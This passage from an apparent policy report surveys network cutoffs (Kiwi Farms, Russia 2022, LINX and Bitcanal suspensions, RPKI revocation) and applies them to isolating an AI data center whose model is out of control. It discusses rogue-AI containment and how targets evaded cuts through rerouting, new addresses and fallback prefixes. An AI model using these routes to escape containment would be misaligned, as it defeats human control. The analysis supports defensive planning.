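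In *No Easy Way Out* (2023), Vu, Hutchings and Anderson tracked the 2022 disruption of the forum Kiwi Farms, using more than ten million posts from its history, traffic data and company statements. The site was completely down from 19 to 26 September and again from 23 to 29 October. From 23 October, several carriers, including the tier-1 carriers Lumen, Arelion, GTT and Zayo, at times rejected or null-routed its route announcements. The site came back by routing through other carriers. Activity fell by about half. About 87% of casual users left, and half of the core members stayed.

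Fong-Jones (2023), one of the campaign's leaders, disputes part of this in her slides *Reverse engineering hate*. She says that four months was too soon to measure a process that takes years, and that some apparent newcomers may have been old members who had lost their passwords. However, her account supports the paper's view that the cut was hard to achieve. She reports that twelve volunteers spent thousands of hours over 16 months and persuaded 42 providers to drop the site.

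The site's owner had made it hard to cut off by buying data center space, transit, addresses and protection separately, through a series of shell companies. The campaigners had to complain to the site's own network first, wait about a week, and then go up the chain of suppliers, waiting several weeks at each step. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *How hate sites evade the censor*, they needed six months, to April 2023, to get every tier-1 carrier to drop the site. The blocks were not continuous. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) reports that the owner claimed in January 2023 that no tier-1 carrier was still null-routing the site, and that he had asked forum users who were customers of those carriers to complain as well.

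On 27 July 2023, Hurricane Electric rejected a block of IPv6 addresses that the network IncogNET had begun to announce for the site's owner. IncogNET bought transit from Crunchbits, which connected to Hurricane Electric. A second carrier had not yet updated its filters, so the block's only working path ran through Hurricane Electric. According to IncogNET's account in LowEndBox's *Free Speech Hurricane*, Hurricane Electric gave no notice and later rejected the larger block the addresses came from. A Hurricane Electric employee cited a violation of the company's acceptable-use policy and said he had seen only a couple of such cases in nearly 20 years there.

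The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to the blocking, though it called the forum's conduct indefensible. It was concerned first that many smaller networks depend on tier-1 carriers, which are too far removed from publishers to know much about what they are blocking. EFF also expected the pressure to grow, because a carrier that gave way once would find it hard to refuse a state attorney general who wanted to block a site about abortion. EFF wanted the police and courts to pursue the harassers instead. At the time, the forum was still reachable at another web address and through Tor, a network that hides where a service is located.

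Supporters of the cut think EFF weighed only one kind of censorship. Alejandra Caraballo of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, quoted by The Washington Post in 2023, argued that threats against people with less power can silence them too. Fong-Jones compares extreme hate speech to malware, which carriers already act against, and links the site to three documented suicides. The carriers could also cite their own contracts. Zayo had dropped the site in 2022 because it concluded that the site had broken Zayo's acceptable-use policy.

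The two sides differ mainly over who should decide. The campaigners turned to carriers because the police and courts had not stopped the harassment. EFF wanted the police and courts to be made to act, which offered little to people who were being harassed in the meantime. Hurricane Electric's refusal to explain which part of its policy the site had broken gives some support to EFF's doubt about how well carriers can judge content.

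The cut did not last. By December 2025 the forum was running on its owner's servers in several countries. Yen notes that it stayed online on 18 November 2025, when an outage at Cloudflare took down much larger sites.

### Sanctions on hosts in 2025

Governments have since tried financial sanctions against "bulletproof" hosts, which sell service on the understanding that they will ignore complaints. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries in May 2025, and the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian host Aeza Group in July. Sanctions bar companies within the issuing government's reach from dealing with the host, but they don't withdraw its routes. Both hosts moved network resources to other companies. In November 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, a British company it said Aeza had used as a front to move its addresses after the July sanctions. A host's old AS can therefore disappear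 from the routing table while its customers' servers remain reachable under another AS.

### What made a cut hold

Cuts worked best against companies with few carriers. Krebs had to convince two companies to isolate McColo, and Atrivo was down to one carrier. Kiwi Farms had dozens of suppliers, most of which didn't know who their customer was. But a company with few carriers could undo a cut by signing with one new carrier.

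The cutoffs were also easier because the targets were clearly identifiable in the routing system. McColo, Atrivo and 3FN had their own networks, so a carrier could drop them without cutting off many unrelated customers. Level 3 could null-route the SSHPsychos address blocks for the same reason. But such a target can escape by taking new addresses, as SSHPsychos did before the null route was in place.

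Agreement among carriers mattered most. Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric agreed to cut off McColo, but Telia, which was not part of the agreement, reconnected it four days later. In the 3FN case, a court ordered carriers to disconnect the company, and the order also covered its equipment and money. Vu and colleagues conclude from the Kiwi Farms case that a series of orders against individual suppliers is unlikely to work unless the authorities can also stop the people who keep a site running.

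A frontier cluster would be harder to cut off in some respects. Its owner would probably be a large company with more carriers than McColo had, private links to other sites, and lawyers. Carriers dropped the hosting companies for breaking abuse rules, and a cluster that serves millions of paying customers would give them no such reason until something had gone badly wrong. Some carriers might also earn a lot of money from the owner.

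An AI data center would be easier to cut off in other ways. Kiwi Farms' owner could buy replacement servers and ship them to another data center, and SSHPsychos could change addresses in a day. Nobody can move a building full of AI servers that quickly, and everyone would know whose it was, so a reseller would be unlikely to connect it by mistake. If the owner wanted the cut, it could disable its own ports and would need the carriers only as a second barrier. The cut would be difficult if the owner refused or had lost control of the machines.

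In that case, McColo's 12-hour reconnection on a Saturday is the most important part of this history. At Trend Micro's peak figure of 15 megabytes per second, a connection of that length could carry about 650 gigabytes, and a cluster's links are far faster than McColo's. If a single carrier restored service for an afternoon, it could let out whatever the other carriers were trying to contain.

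## What did Cogent and Lumen's withdrawal from Russia in 2022 achieve?

Unlike McColo, which had two carriers and servers in one city, Russia had thousands of networks when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the largest of them bought transit from several foreign carriers at once. In early March two of those carriers, the American companies Cogent and Lumen, announced that they were pulling out of the country. Russia stayed online, and several research groups recorded how routing changed.

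### Two announcements

On 3 March, Cogent emailed its Russian customers to say that it would end all their services at 5 pm GMT the next day, citing economic sanctions and the worsening security situation. Its chief executive, Dave Schaeffer, gave the press another reason, saying that he did not want the Russian government to use Cogent's network for cyberattacks or disinformation and that "our goal is not to hurt anyone", as quoted in Engadget's *Internet backbone provider Cogent cuts off service to Russia*. He told Bajak and Ortutay (2022), in *War censorship exposes Putin's leaky internet controls*, that money had not driven the decision, though he conceded that the ruble's fall could make it hard to collect payments. On 4 March, Bartz reported for Reuters that some Russian clients had asked for extensions and that Cogent was trying to accommodate them.

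Kentik ranked Cogent's Russian customers by transited IPv4 space, the number of addresses that other networks could reach through Cogent and then that customer. The top five included both national fiber operators, Rostelecom and Transtelecom (TTK), and two of the three big mobile companies, Megafon and VEON. According to Madory, Cogent also served the search engine Yandex and StormWall, which was protecting three of the 31 Russian websites on a Ukrainian target list for volunteer hackers.

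On 7 March, Lumen said that it would stop selling new services in Russia and had ended an agreement with one Russian financial institution. On 8 March, it said that it was leaving the market altogether because of the security risk and the danger of "state action". Brian Krebs, on his blog Krebs on Security (2022), took this to mean that Lumen would stop routing traffic for organizations based in Russia.

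Lumen said that it had disconnected its physical network in Russia "all the way down to the hardware" and no longer peered with other carriers there, but that it still served internet providers outside Russia that routed traffic into the country. This business was much larger than the one it closed. Kentik estimated that Lumen was the top international transit provider to Russia, with Rostelecom, TTK and all three mobile companies as customers, and Lumen served them from abroad. Madory wrote in a tweet that if Lumen was only closing a small Russian office, "then it isn't a big deal" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *Lumen Says It'll Exit Russia*, 2022).

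### What the routing data recorded

VEON and TTK lost their transit from Cogent at 17:05 UTC on 4 March, five minutes after the deadline. Three days later Rostelecom and Megafon were still using Cogent. In an October talk to network operators, *Internet impacts due to the war in Ukraine* (2022), Madory reported that Cogent had reconnected VEON the week after the cutoff and had never disconnected Rostelecom and some other Russian customers, and that Lumen's statement had "no practical effect".

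RIPE NCC's researchers counted adjacencies, which are pairs of networks that appear next to each other in the paths that routers announce. Aben (2022), in *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet*, compared the Russian neighbors of three tier-1 carriers on 1 February and 19 March:

| Carrier | Russian adjacencies gained | Russian adjacencies lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arelion | 6 | 13 | −7 |
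| Lumen | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Cogent | 0 | 8 | −8 |

TTK was the most notable of the eight networks that Cogent lost. Arelion lost more adjacencies than either Cogent or Lumen, though the study does not list it among the carriers that had announced limits on their Russian business. The study has no comparable count for a quiet period, so part of each loss may be ordinary turnover. The data also cannot distinguish a large transit customer from a small peer.

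ThousandEyes' *Russia and the Global Internet* (2022) compares routing tables from 32 monitors around the world on 8 February and 8 March, counting how often each carrier appeared directly upstream of Rostelecom. Cogent appeared over 140% more often on 8 March, four days after it had supposedly left, while Lumen's count fell slightly. ThousandEyes also traced traffic from Atlanta that Cogent handed to Rostelecom in Frankfurt on 7 March, and found Cogent exchanging traffic with another Russian carrier, Rascom, in Stockholm and Copenhagen.

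### Why the measurements don't conflict

Large Russian carriers extend their own networks to cities such as Frankfurt and connect to foreign carriers there. Bajak and Ortutay reported that Cogent and Lumen had cut their direct connections inside Russia but left those outside it open. Routing tables don't show where two networks connect, so the adjacency between Cogent and Rostelecom looks the same whether they meet in Moscow or Frankfurt, and it disappears only when they close their last link. Aben's team also looked for the cities where Cogent and Rostelecom interconnected and found no evidence that the two had lost any major meeting point by 17 March.

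VEON lost Cogent on 4 March and had it back the following week, so comparing 1 February with 19 March would probably not show the gap. TTK's loss lasted long enough to show up in that comparison.

ThousandEyes doesn't explain why Cogent appeared more often above Rostelecom. Lumen's February count was nearly ten times Cogent's, so if Lumen's count was 10, Cogent's rose from about 1 to about 2.4. A small share of Lumen's paths moving to Cogent could account for much of that rise, without either company installing a new link. The count measures which paths the monitors' routers preferred, not how much traffic those paths carried.

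The data suggest that Cogent dropped some Russian customers but kept its largest, while Lumen gave up very little of the business that connected Russia to the rest of the world.

### Speed, price and reachability afterward

Other carriers therefore had only a small gap to fill. VEON and TTK already bought transit from Lumen, and Madory thought Lumen might end up carrying more Russian traffic than before. Arelion and the Australian carrier Telstra also kept exchanging traffic with Russian networks abroad. None of the measurements shows how Cogent's former traffic was divided among the other carriers.

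Aben found signs of congestion on the networks of Rostelecom and TTK. The delay on traffic to them had been steady before the invasion, but afterward it began to rise and fall with the time of day. He could not say what caused the change. Russian websites were also facing denial-of-service attacks in those weeks, so the lost transit may not have been the main reason. Kazakhstan's main provider developed the same pattern. The country's users depend heavily on VEON and Megafon to reach the rest of the internet, so a cut aimed at Russia could slow their connections too.

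The withdrawal hardly reduced the reachability of Russian networks. *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (Trusin, Bertholdo and Santanna, 2022) compared the routes visible at five exchanges on four continents between 19 February and 29 April. On average, 10.94% of the Russian networks visible at an exchange on the first date were no longer visible there on the last. The figure for Ukraine, whose cables and power stations were under attack, was 11.12%. But new Russian networks also appeared at the exchanges, and the total number of Russian networks and prefixes rose. The study covered only routes that members shared openly at the exchanges, so a network missing from its data could still have been reachable through a transit carrier.

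The evidence on price is weaker. In *Two Months of War*, written for the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, Kolkman (2022) reported that some Russian providers had lost their ports at important exchanges, which lengthened their routes and raised their transit costs. He gave no figures, and he was describing the effects of the exchanges' decisions, not of Cogent and Lumen's withdrawal.

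Aben expected any larger effect to take time, because transit contracts usually run for a year and carriers might decline to renew them. In his October talk, Madory still described Russia as well connected, but it was too early to test Aben's expectation because some contracts in force in March had not yet expired. Two years later, at least one foreign carrier appeared to be adding a connection in Russia. Bhatia (2024), in *Bharti Airtel starts peering in Russia*, noticed that the Indian company Airtel had listed a 100-gigabit-per-second port at the main Moscow exchange. The port would not replace lost transit, and Bhatia first asked whether Airtel was routing anything through it.

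### The argument over internet sanctions

Ukraine had asked for much broader measures than Cogent and Lumen took. On 28 February its Ministry of Digital Transformation asked ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, to revoke .ru and Russia's other top-level domains and to shut down the DNS root servers in Russia. The ministry also asked RIPE NCC to withdraw Russian members' right to use their IP addresses. Both organizations refused.

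On 10 March 2022, engineers, officials and members of the European Parliament published an open letter, *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*. Bill Woodcock, who runs the internet infrastructure nonprofit Packet Clearing House, helped lead the effort, and Madory signed the letter. The signatories called it disproportionate to disconnect a whole population, because people would be left with only the information their government chose to give them. They also assessed each of Ukraine's requests. In their view, revoking .ru would mainly hurt Russian-speaking civilians, while the military probably did not depend on outside DNS servers. Disabling root servers would be pointless, since anyone can copy the public data they hold, and a network that lost its right to a block of addresses could keep using it.

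The signatories proposed a blocklist instead. A new body would decide, through open procedures and consensus, which military or propaganda agencies had broken international norms and publish their addresses and domain names as data feeds. Network operators could subscribe and drop the listed traffic automatically, as many already do with spammers. Woodcock (2022), in *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, told other operators that the feeds would be empty 99% of the time.

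Some operators disliked even this. Mel Beckman replied that it was "a colossal mistake to weaponize the Internet", and Woodcock answered that they agreed, since pulling the plug on countries was inappropriate. That did not fully answer Beckman's objection, which was to using routing as a weapon at all. In *Censorship*, Knodel (2022) complained on a mailing list for internet researchers that the group had ignored the proposal's knock-on effects in more consequential political forums. She took the quarrel as proof that there was no consensus.

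The Internet Society also objected to the carriers' own actions. In *How Refusing Russian Networks Will Impact the Internet*, Campbell and Gahnberg (2022) distinguish carriers that only close their direct links, as they say Cogent and Lumen did, from carriers that also filter routes they receive from other networks. A network that loses one direct link still has a path to the internet "unless all transit providers filter". Filtering worries them more, because networks accept each other's routes on the understanding that only technical and commercial reasons will decide which ones they use. They fear that carriers filtering for political reasons will set a precedent for governments that want to censor. Access Now's *Civil society letter to Biden Admin re Russia sanctions and internet access* (2022) warned the US president that cutting access would hurt Russians who were organizing against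 the war.

A few people wanted Russia cut off completely. Sergey Vovnenko, a convicted Ukrainian cybercriminal whom Krebs interviewed, hoped that Russians might then rebel against Putin. The measurements can't test that hope, because nobody disconnected Russia completely. The G7 governments instead exempted internet infrastructure from their sanctions, according to Kolkman. In his October talk, Madory still listed internet-level sanctions as a possibility.

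Critics and supporters of the blocklist thus agreed that Russia should stay connected. They disagreed about whether a list that began with a few military addresses would stay short, and about who could legitimately maintain it. The list might also have achieved less than its supporters hoped, because some of the most likely targets had already restricted access from abroad. The Russian defense ministry's website was refusing visitors with foreign addresses, and on 26 February Rostelecom had stopped announcing the routes of Russia's e-government platform outside the country.

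### From a country to a building

Rostelecom's action is closer to the case of a single data center than anything Cogent or Lumen did. Rostelecom controlled the platform's routes to the outside world and removed them when it chose. Russia as a whole had no such point of control. Trusin and colleagues observed 3,749 Russian networks from the Australian exchange alone, and no foreign carrier supplied them all. The example facility has four links, which its owner could easily list.

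Cogent and Lumen also did not set out to isolate anyone. Schaeffer told Bajak and Ortutay that Cogent had "no desire to cut off Russian individuals". Russia stayed online when a few carriers acted alone, for their own reasons, and made exceptions for customers who asked. That is poor evidence that carriers would fail if they all tried to cut off one site.

Cogent and Lumen could both say that they had left Russia while they carried Russian traffic in Germany. An order to disconnect a data center could leave a similar gap, depending on its wording. The owner may have leased fiber to another city and connected to Carrier A there. If the order told Carrier A only to disconnect equipment at the site's address, Carrier A could comply and leave that link working. The order would have to name the customer and its AS or prefixes, and apply wherever the carrier connects to that customer.

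A partial cut would also contain a data center less than the Russian case might suggest. Schaeffer expected Cogent's departure to impair video in Russia but leave plenty of bandwidth for smaller files. For an AI cluster, the harmful instructions may be small files, and even a terabyte would take only 80 seconds over a single link of the size that Airtel listed in Moscow.

The objections to collective punishment are much weaker when the target is one company's building. Unlike VEON, which carries traffic for Kazakhstan, an edge network carries none for a neighboring country. The company's paying customers would still lose the service, and some of them might be hospitals or government offices. Campbell and Gahnberg's worry about precedent, which resembles EFF's over Kiwi Farms, would also still apply.

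## Can an internet exchange point disconnect a member?

On 11 March 2022, a week after Cogent's deadline for ending service in Russia, the London Internet Exchange (LINX) suspended Rostelecom and Megafon, two of Cogent's largest Russian customers. LINX could act alone because an exchange runs the switches its members share and can turn off any port on them. The effect of a suspension depends on the member's other connections, and neither Rostelecom nor Megafon relied heavily on LINX.

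### What an exchange controls

The exchange LINX had switches in sixteen London data centers and connected more than 950 AS numbers, according to DatacenterDynamics' *London Internet Exchange disconnects Megafon and Rostelecom*. Equinix, an American company that runs commercial exchanges inside its data centers, allows one hardware address per port so that its staff can trace abusive traffic to the network that sent it.

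Many exchanges also run a route server, like the one in Los Angeles that still held McColo's prefixes, but members can open BGP sessions directly with one another over the same switches. Packet Clearing House's *Internet Exchange Point Policy Documents* explains that the exchange's rules cover the shared network, while peering agreements are between the participants and don't involve the exchange. If an exchange removes a member from its route server, the direct sessions continue, but turning off the member's port ends all its sessions there.

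Most exchanges can't disconnect private interconnects. When two companies have equipment in the same building, the link is often a cable between their racks, called a cross-connect, which the building's operator usually installs. Equinix runs both buildings and exchanges, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) applies to everything it sells, so it could disable a customer's exchange port and cross-connects together. A member's transit also doesn't depend on the exchange, unless the member buys it from another member over the exchange port.

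A member that joins through a reseller, without its own port, also depends on the reseller for access. Under separate terms from LINX (2025), these members acknowledge that reliance, and one clause covers suspension by the reseller.

### The example facility loses its port

If the exchange turns off the example facility's port, outgoing traffic moves to Carriers A and B before incoming traffic does. The facility's router immediately detects that the link is down and reroutes its outgoing traffic. The other members' ports are still up, so their routers detect the failure only after receiving nothing from the facility for a set time, for which the BGP standard suggests 90 seconds. Until then, they keep sending packets that never arrive. The exchange can avoid this loss by blocking the BGP sessions first and turning off the port once traffic has moved.

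The port becomes important once the carriers have gone:

| What the facility has lost | User whose provider peers with it at the exchange | User whose provider does not | Owner's other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange port | Connected through Carrier A or B | Connected through Carrier A or B | Connected over the private link |
| Both carriers | Connected across the exchange | Cut off | Connected over the private link |
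| Both carriers and the port | Cut off | Cut off | Connected over the private link |

The users marked as cut off could still get through if the owner relayed their traffic from another site. A facility with ports at several exchanges would also keep more users. Trusin and colleagues cite an estimate that a network connected to ten exchanges can reach 56% of all ASes. If only the carriers cut off a well-connected cluster, more than half of the world's networks could still reach it, though the share of users might be quite different.

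### The rules at four exchanges

LINX, AMS-IX in Amsterdam and DE-CIX, which began in Frankfurt, are Europe's best-known exchanges. They and Equinix can all suspend a member, but on different grounds and through different procedures. The table draws on LINX's *Membership Agreement* (2025), AMS-IX's *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), DE-CIX's global terms (2025) and Equinix's policy.

| Exchange | Main grounds | Notice | Who decides | Check on the decision |
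|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINX | Non-payment, serious breach, legal risk | As much as LINX considers practical | LINX; its board judges legal risk | Members' vote at the next general meeting; English courts |
| AMS-IX | Harm to the platform or other customers, an authority's order, likely breach of law | None if its operations center finds harm; otherwise "reasonable" | AMS-IX | Amsterdam court |
| DE-CIX | Threat to the platform, non-payment | None stated for protective blocks; 14 days for non-payment | DE-CIX, at its reasonable discretion | Must choose whom to block so as to limit disruption overall |
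| Equinix | Illegal or harmful use, including hacking | None stated in the policy | Equinix | None stated in the policy; the customer's contract prevails in a conflict |

If an AI model in the example facility were breaking into other companies' computers, Equinix could suspend service because its policy names unauthorized access as a violation. AMS-IX could act against conduct likely to break the law, but it would have to give reasonable notice first unless the intrusions also harmed its platform or its other customers' traffic. DE-CIX can block a customer at any time to protect its platform. To end the contract over a breach, DE-CIX must show that the breach threatens the platform or its own interests, and that a technical measure such as a block would not be enough.

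LINX normally gives a member 30 days to remedy a breach. Its clause on legal risk lets the board act without that delay if serving a member may put LINX in breach of a legal requirement, or creates an unacceptable legal risk "in the UK or any other country". An order from a British court or regulator would clearly qualify. The board could also cite pressure from a foreign government, because the clause extends beyond the UK.

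The terms of LINX and AMS-IX protect them from large damages claims if they wrongly suspend a data center. Both exchanges limit their liability to roughly a year's fees and exclude lost profits, with exceptions for deliberate misconduct. AMS-IX can also end a contract without giving a reason, on three months' notice.

LINX's earlier rules (LINX, 2020) let a suspended member appeal through a set procedure and promised at least 30 days to put a breach right before termination. The 2025 agreement removed the separate appeal. In *Preparing LINX for the next 30 years*, Pieter Knook (2024), who chaired the board, gave its reasons for replacing the old rules: the text was nearly 30 years old, LINX had patched it almost every year, and it lacked standard legal protection for LINX and its members.

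Members can still vote at the general meeting on whether to end a suspended member's membership. The board or any three members can call the vote, and if a majority doesn't back termination, the suspension normally ends. If nobody calls a vote, the membership ends automatically when the meeting closes.

### Bitcanal, 2018

Bitcanal, the Portuguese hosting company mentioned earlier, repeatedly hijacked prefixes, meaning it announced addresses that belonged to someone else. In 2014 it announced a block belonging to the attorney general of Texas. It used exchanges to send such routes directly to other members, who seldom check the routes they receive from peers, as Doug Madory explains in APNIC's *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory* (2018).

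On 25 June 2018 the security researcher Ronald Guilmette described the hijacks on a mailing list for network operators and asked why carriers still served Bitcanal. In *AS3266*, another operator, Job, found Bitcanal at six exchanges and connected to the route servers at most of them. He reasoned that "connectivity is connectivity", so the exchanges were as much at fault as any carrier.

Its connections then fell in roughly this order:

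| Date in 2018 | Connection lost |
|---|---|
| After 25 June | Transit from GTT, then from Cogent |
| By 6 July | Transit from the Belgian carrier BICS, which had connected it for a few days |
| 5 July | LINX |
| 6 July | FranceIX |
| By 9 July | AMS-IX |
| 9 July, 16:46 UTC | Peering with Hurricane Electric |
| 10 July, 11:40 UTC | Transit from the Portuguese carrier IP Telecom |

*AS3266* (Paseka, 2018) is the source of the dates for LINX and FranceIX. They are based on when Paseka noticed that Bitcanal's addresses there had stopped responding, so the exchanges may have acted slightly earlier.

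Bitcanal lost its direct link to Cogent well before Cogent stopped carrying its traffic. *AS3266* (Korsbäck, 2018) reports that three Bitcanal routes were still visible on 9 July, all running through Cogent to IP Telecom. Those routes depended on IP Telecom's decision the next day. Three of Bitcanal's address blocks moved to another host, Meerfarbig, which dropped them when it learned where they had come from. A network linked to Bitcanal also returned through the carrier M247.

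After 10 July Bitcanal still appeared to have a port at ESPANIX, a Spanish exchange, but Madory considered it effectively cut off from the global internet because it had no transit left. Cutting it off had taken 15 days, and Madory reports that removing it from LINX and AMS-IX required coordination behind the scenes.

DE-CIX had reportedly expelled Bitcanal the year before, but the other exchanges had kept it. Madory wondered whether they would have acted sooner if they had known about the expulsion. DE-CIX's procedure is deliberately slow. Thomas King of DE-CIX said, in a message quoted in *AS3266* (Nussbacher, 2018), that the exchange investigated complaints, collected evidence and expelled only a small number of notorious rule breakers, as a last resort.

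### LINX and the Russian carriers, 2022

LINX suspended Rostelecom and Megafon 15 days after Russia invaded Ukraine because of who owned or controlled them. Knook told members that the LINX board had taken legal advice on sanctions against named individuals and the companies they owned or ultimately controlled. LINX was also asking other members about their ownership, according to internetnews.me's *LINX Suspends Two Russian Members due to Sanctions* (2022).

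Aben saw Megafon's connections change on the day of the suspension. But Megafon said its traffic through LINX had fallen a great deal in recent years and it had already planned to leave in 2022, according to the Ukrainian report *Російських операторів відключили ще від однієї точки обміну інтернет-трафіком*. Rostelecom made a similar statement. Both companies had an interest in playing down the loss, but routing data support them. Trusin and colleagues found no fall in the number of Russian routes at LINX, and other members still offered paths there through the two suspended networks.

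The study also compared LINX with AMS-IX in Amsterdam, where the number of directly connected Russian networks had not changed. By late April, 3.7% of the Russian networks visible at LINX before the war had disappeared from it, compared with 14.7% at AMS-IX. Something other than LINX's suspension must explain most of these losses. The study would have missed any private peering that Rostelecom and Megafon lost.

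Russian networks also left exchanges other than LINX. Kolkman lists three networks that exchanges disconnected between 28 February and 1 March, and five more between 8 and 15 March. They included a video service and the telecoms arm of a pipeline company. He does not name the exchanges or say whether each disconnection was the exchange's choice.

### What the law asks of exchanges

Exchanges must follow sanctions like other companies, but they have to work out for themselves who controls a member. LINX is British and had to follow British sanctions, while exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt are under EU law. DE-CIX's current terms treat sanctions as an event beyond its control, like a flood or a war, so it doesn't have to provide the service while the sanctions last. After 60 days, either side can cancel the order.

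The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive, which sets security duties for essential services, also covers exchange operators above a minimum size. They must manage risks to their networks and report serious incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. These duties could justify blocking a member that endangers the exchange, but they don't make the exchange responsible for what a member does elsewhere. The directive defines an exchange as a facility that does not alter or interfere with the traffic between its members.

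### Neutrality and emergencies

The argument for neutrality is that an exchange's members, who are often competitors, connect to it because it treats them alike. If it judged their conduct, they would have reason to move their traffic to private interconnects that it doesn't control. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2022) lists LINX's suspensions and Cogent's withdrawal among the unintended consequences of government sanctions.

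Madory drew the opposite lesson from Bitcanal. He argued in the APNIC article that exchanges are "not just a neutral transport bus anymore" because they offer a service that malicious networks can exploit. He thought an exchange could reasonably disconnect a member for abuse committed elsewhere, to reduce the risk to its own members.

The case for suspending Bitcanal was strong because it used the exchanges' own switches and route servers to spread false routes. An exchange can stop that and remain neutral in any sensible sense. In an AI emergency, the harm would probably occur on computers far from the exchange, and the traffic causing it would be encrypted and mixed with that of paying customers. Exchange staff could not tell from the packets whether a model was out of control. In 2018 several exchanges could not even check the claims about Bitcanal, because they kept no records of the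 routes their members had announced.

An exchange that suspended a cluster on its own initiative would therefore be relying on someone else's account of the facts. An order from a court or regulator would give it better evidence and, at LINX and AMS-IX, a clear contractual ground. Waiting for an order could take hours or days, though, and a mistaken suspension does little damage to a facility that still has two carriers. A justified suspension also has little effect at that stage, because the port matters only after the carriers have been cut.

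For that reason, it seems sensible to let exchanges act first in an emergency if the suspension is short. LINX's current rules handle this badly. A suspended member stays disconnected until LINX lifts the suspension or the members next meet, and if nobody calls a vote at that meeting, its membership ends permanently. If suspensions instead expired after a few days unless a court or regulator confirmed them, the exchange could act quickly without deciding alone whether a member stays disconnected.

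## Could registries or courts cut off a network by revoking its routing certificates?

Revoking a network's routing certificate usually leaves it online, because other networks treat a route without a certificate much more leniently than a route that contradicts one. The five regional internet registries (RIRs) carry no traffic for their members, but they run a certificate system that many networks consult before accepting a route. A registry that changed a certificate could therefore affect routing decisions at thousands of networks without contacting any of them.

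### From the registry to the router

BGP doesn't check whether a network is entitled to the address blocks it announces, which is how Bitcanal could announce other people's addresses. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) adds a check by tying address blocks to cryptographic keys, much as the certificates behind secure websites tie domain names to keys.

The registries are at the top of the system. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), a study of RPKI's standards and software, explains that they certify the organizations below them, which can certify others in turn. For the example facility, the registry signs a certificate that links the owner's key to its addresses. The owner uses the key to sign a route origin authorization (ROA), a statement that the facility's AS may announce the /22. A ROA can also set a maximum prefix length. If the maximum is /24, the facility can announce its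 block in smaller pieces, but if it is /22, an announcement of a /23 fails the check.

The owner or the registry publishes these signed files in a public repository. A network that uses them runs a validator, a program that downloads the files and checks their signatures back to a registry. The validator then gives the network's routers a list of authorized prefixes, with the AS and maximum length for each. The routers compare every route they receive with this list, a practice called route origin validation (ROV).

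*Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines three possible results of the comparison. A route is valid if at least one ROA covers its prefix, names its AS and allows its length. It is invalid if ROAs cover the prefix but none matches the route. If no ROA covers the prefix, the result is "not found". Each network decides how to act on the result, and those that enforce ROV drop invalid routes and accept the others.

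### What a revocation does to the example facility

*Adverse Actions by a Certification Authority (CA) or Repository Manager* (RFC 8211; Kent and Ma, 2017) describes what a registry could do to an address holder against its wishes. If the registry deletes or revokes the facility's ROA, other networks have no evidence about who may announce the /22. The route changes from valid to not found, and networks keep accepting it. Revoking the owner's whole certificate would have the same effect on routes covered by any ROA signed under it. The facility would stay reachable but lose its protection against hijackers.

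It is impractical for networks to reject "not found" routes, which no ROA covers, because they would lose more than a third of the routing table. In February 2026, 37.7% of IPv4 routes worldwide were not found, 60.3% were valid and 2.0% were invalid, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). If nearly every address holder published ROAs, networks might begin to reject the remaining routes, and revocation would become a much more effective way to cut a network off.

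To make the route invalid today, the registry would need a ROA that covers the /22 and names a different AS, such as AS 0, a reserved number that no network can use. The registry would also have to remove the facility's own ROA, because one matching ROA is enough to keep a route valid.

| Change in RPKI | Result for the /22 | What networks that enforce ROV do |
|---|---|---|
| The registry removes the facility's ROA, and no other ROA covers the /22 | Not found | Accept the route |
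| The registry adds a conflicting ROA but leaves the facility's own | Valid | Accept the route |
| The registry removes the facility's ROA and adds a conflicting one | Invalid | Drop the route |
| The registry removes the facility's ROA, and the owner has a ROA for a /16 around it that names another AS | Invalid | Drop the /22 and use the /16 if someone announces it |

In the last case, the owner's own ROA causes the damage. Cooper, Heilman and colleagues (2013), in *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities*, identified this as a side effect of the rules that stop a hijacker from announcing a small piece of somebody else's block. The facility would stay reachable, however, if the owner announced the /16 from another data center and relayed the traffic over its backbone. Such fallbacks are common in IPv6. For two-thirds of the 3,838 prefixes with invalid routes that Tian and colleagues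 examined on 30 June 2026, the same AS also announced a larger covering block that was not invalid.

A registry would often have the keys it needed to replace a network's ROAs directly. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) reports that 98% of the 8,403 organizations in the RPKI service of ARIN, North America's registry, let ARIN run the certificate authority for them. Kent and Ma consider holders with this arrangement the most exposed. A large AI company might run its own authority, but its registry could still reissue the company's certificate with a different key and sign new ROAs under that certificate.

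Cooper and colleagues also showed that an authority could cancel ROAs somewhat selectively. In one of their examples, the carrier Sprint wants to cancel a single ROA issued by its customer Continental Broadband. Revoking Continental Broadband's certificate would cancel four other ROAs as well, but Sprint could instead reissue the certificate without a few of its addresses, so that only the target ROA fails. This method works for any block down to a /24, so a registry could target the facility's /22 and spare the owner's other sites, but it couldn't separate two buildings that share a /24.

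### Would revocation make a prefix invisible?

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Vermeer considers compromising the authority that certifies the tier-1 carriers and revoking all their certificates. He writes that other networks would then reject those carriers' route updates, and he quotes Rothenberger and colleagues (2017), who say this "effectively makes the [routing] prefix invisible".

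The claim is about BGPsec, an extension to BGP that hardly anyone uses. With BGPsec, each network on a path signs the route before passing it on, and other routers check the signatures against router certificates. RPKI holds these certificates separately from ROAs, according to *Pruning the Tree* (2025), a critique of RPKI's architecture. Vermeer acknowledges that low adoption limits the tactic, citing a 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security initiative in which only 15% had reviewed or tested a trial version of BGPsec. The survey was not representative, but participants in such an initiative are probably more interested in BGPsec than most operators.

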